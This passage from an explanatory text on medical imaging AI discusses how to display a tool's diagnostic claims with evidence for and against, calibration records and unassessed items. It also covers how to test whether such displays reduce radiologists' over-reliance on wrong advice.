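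Clinicians need more than a list of alternative diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied how the format of a language model's explanation affects radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a summary of the research, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, though a familiar format in medicine, made radiologists more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

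This does not necessarily count against Miller's evaluative AI, because a list of diagnoses can leave out the evidence that distinguishes them. Step-by-step reasoning at least gives the reader individual statements to compare with the film.

### What to put on the screen

A clinician can check a claim only if the display includes evidence that would count against it. The table shows a possible display for the running case, using the weights calculated earlier and an invented calibration record.

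| Part of the display | Left pleural effusion | What the clinician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked film | The whole film, with marks that switch on and off | Whether the sign is visible without a box around it |
| Evidence for | The tool reports an effusion (+9.0 decibans) | Whether anything visible supports the claim |
| Evidence against | No curved upper edge (−5.2 decibans), with the searched area outlined | Whether the edge is really missing |
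| Confidence and calibration | 0.375; of 200 local claims with similar scores, 74 were true | Whether scores like this have been reliable here |
| Not assessed | The angles at the back, because there is no side view | Whether another view could settle the question |

This layout makes it clear that only the tool's own report supports the claim, so the clinician should look for a visible sign before accepting it. A single box labelled "effusion, 38%" would hide this weakness in the evidence.

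Clinicians should see the unmarked film first, but this is not enough to protect them from wrong advice. In the ChestAId experiment, physicians opened the film before the advice appeared and could return to the film at any time, yet they still misread most of the cases where the advice was wrong. Having clinicians record their own reading before they see the claim, as both spinal fracture studies did, may help. However, this takes time, and neither study tested whether the step itself reduced over-reliance.

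Labels on the marked regions should name the sign instead of the disease. A clinician who sees the label "effusion" may check only the mark's location, so a label such as "Is this angle blunted?" is better for directing attention to the angle itself. The display could mark both costophrenic angles so that the clinician can compare them. It should also show whether covering the marked region changed the tool's output, because clinicians will otherwise tend to assume that the tool used that region.

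The calibration record needs to show how often claims were true at several confidence levels, not just on average. ChestAId's confidence was a random number from 65% to 94%, unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Such numbers average about 80%, close to the 75% of advice that was correct, so the scores would have looked roughly calibrated overall even though physicians couldn't use them to judge which advice to trust. Breaking the results down by confidence level would have revealed this.

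The breast cancer study suggests that showing all nine signs from the earlier list might overwhelm a clinician. It seems better to show the few items with the largest weights for and against the claim, and leave the rest a click away. Items that the validator could not assess should stay visible, because a clinician may otherwise take a missing item as a normal result.

### Testing the display

Lago and colleagues propose four criteria for explanations in medical imaging, in this order:

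| Criterion | What it means | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Small changes to the image leave the explanation much the same | Add noise, rotate the image or change the radiation dose, then compare the heatmaps |
| Plausibility | The explanation agrees with expert knowledge | Compare it with radiologists' outlines or with where they look |
| Fidelity | The explanation reflects what the model used | Randomise the model's weights, remove the marked regions, or test the method on a model whose workings are known |
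| Usefulness | The explanation helps clinicians with a particular task | Have clinicians do the task with and without it, and compare accuracy or time |

The first three need no new readings by clinicians, so developers can discard poor methods before they pay for a reader study. A scorecard lists the results, the intended users, the task, and the conditions in which the method is known to fail. Lago and colleagues set no pass marks because they think these should depend on the use.

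A developer who drops implausible heatmap methods before testing fidelity could discard the one that best exposes the tool's mistakes, because a faithful heatmap of a wrong output tends to score badly on plausibility, as in the skin-fold example. It would be safer to measure plausibility only on correct outputs at that stage, or to test fidelity first.

The usefulness test also needs separate results for right and wrong claims. In the ChestAId experiment, boxes led to more correct diagnoses overall than example films (76% compared with 71%), and the diagnoses took less time. A developer who compared only those averages would call boxes more useful and miss that boxes also led to faster agreement with wrong advice.

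A better test would show clinicians true and false claims, with and without the display, and count how many of each they accept. As with the Evidence Sensitivity Gap, the important measure is a difference, here between the acceptance rates for true and false claims, which should grow if the display helps. If both rates fall equally, the display has only made clinicians more sceptical.

Such a test needs many false claims. The ChestAId experiment had 429 readings with wrong advice, and the paper acknowledges that these may have been too few to detect a difference between the two explanations. Some of the false claims should come with a box on a normal structure in the expected place, since clinicians are most likely to miss those errors.
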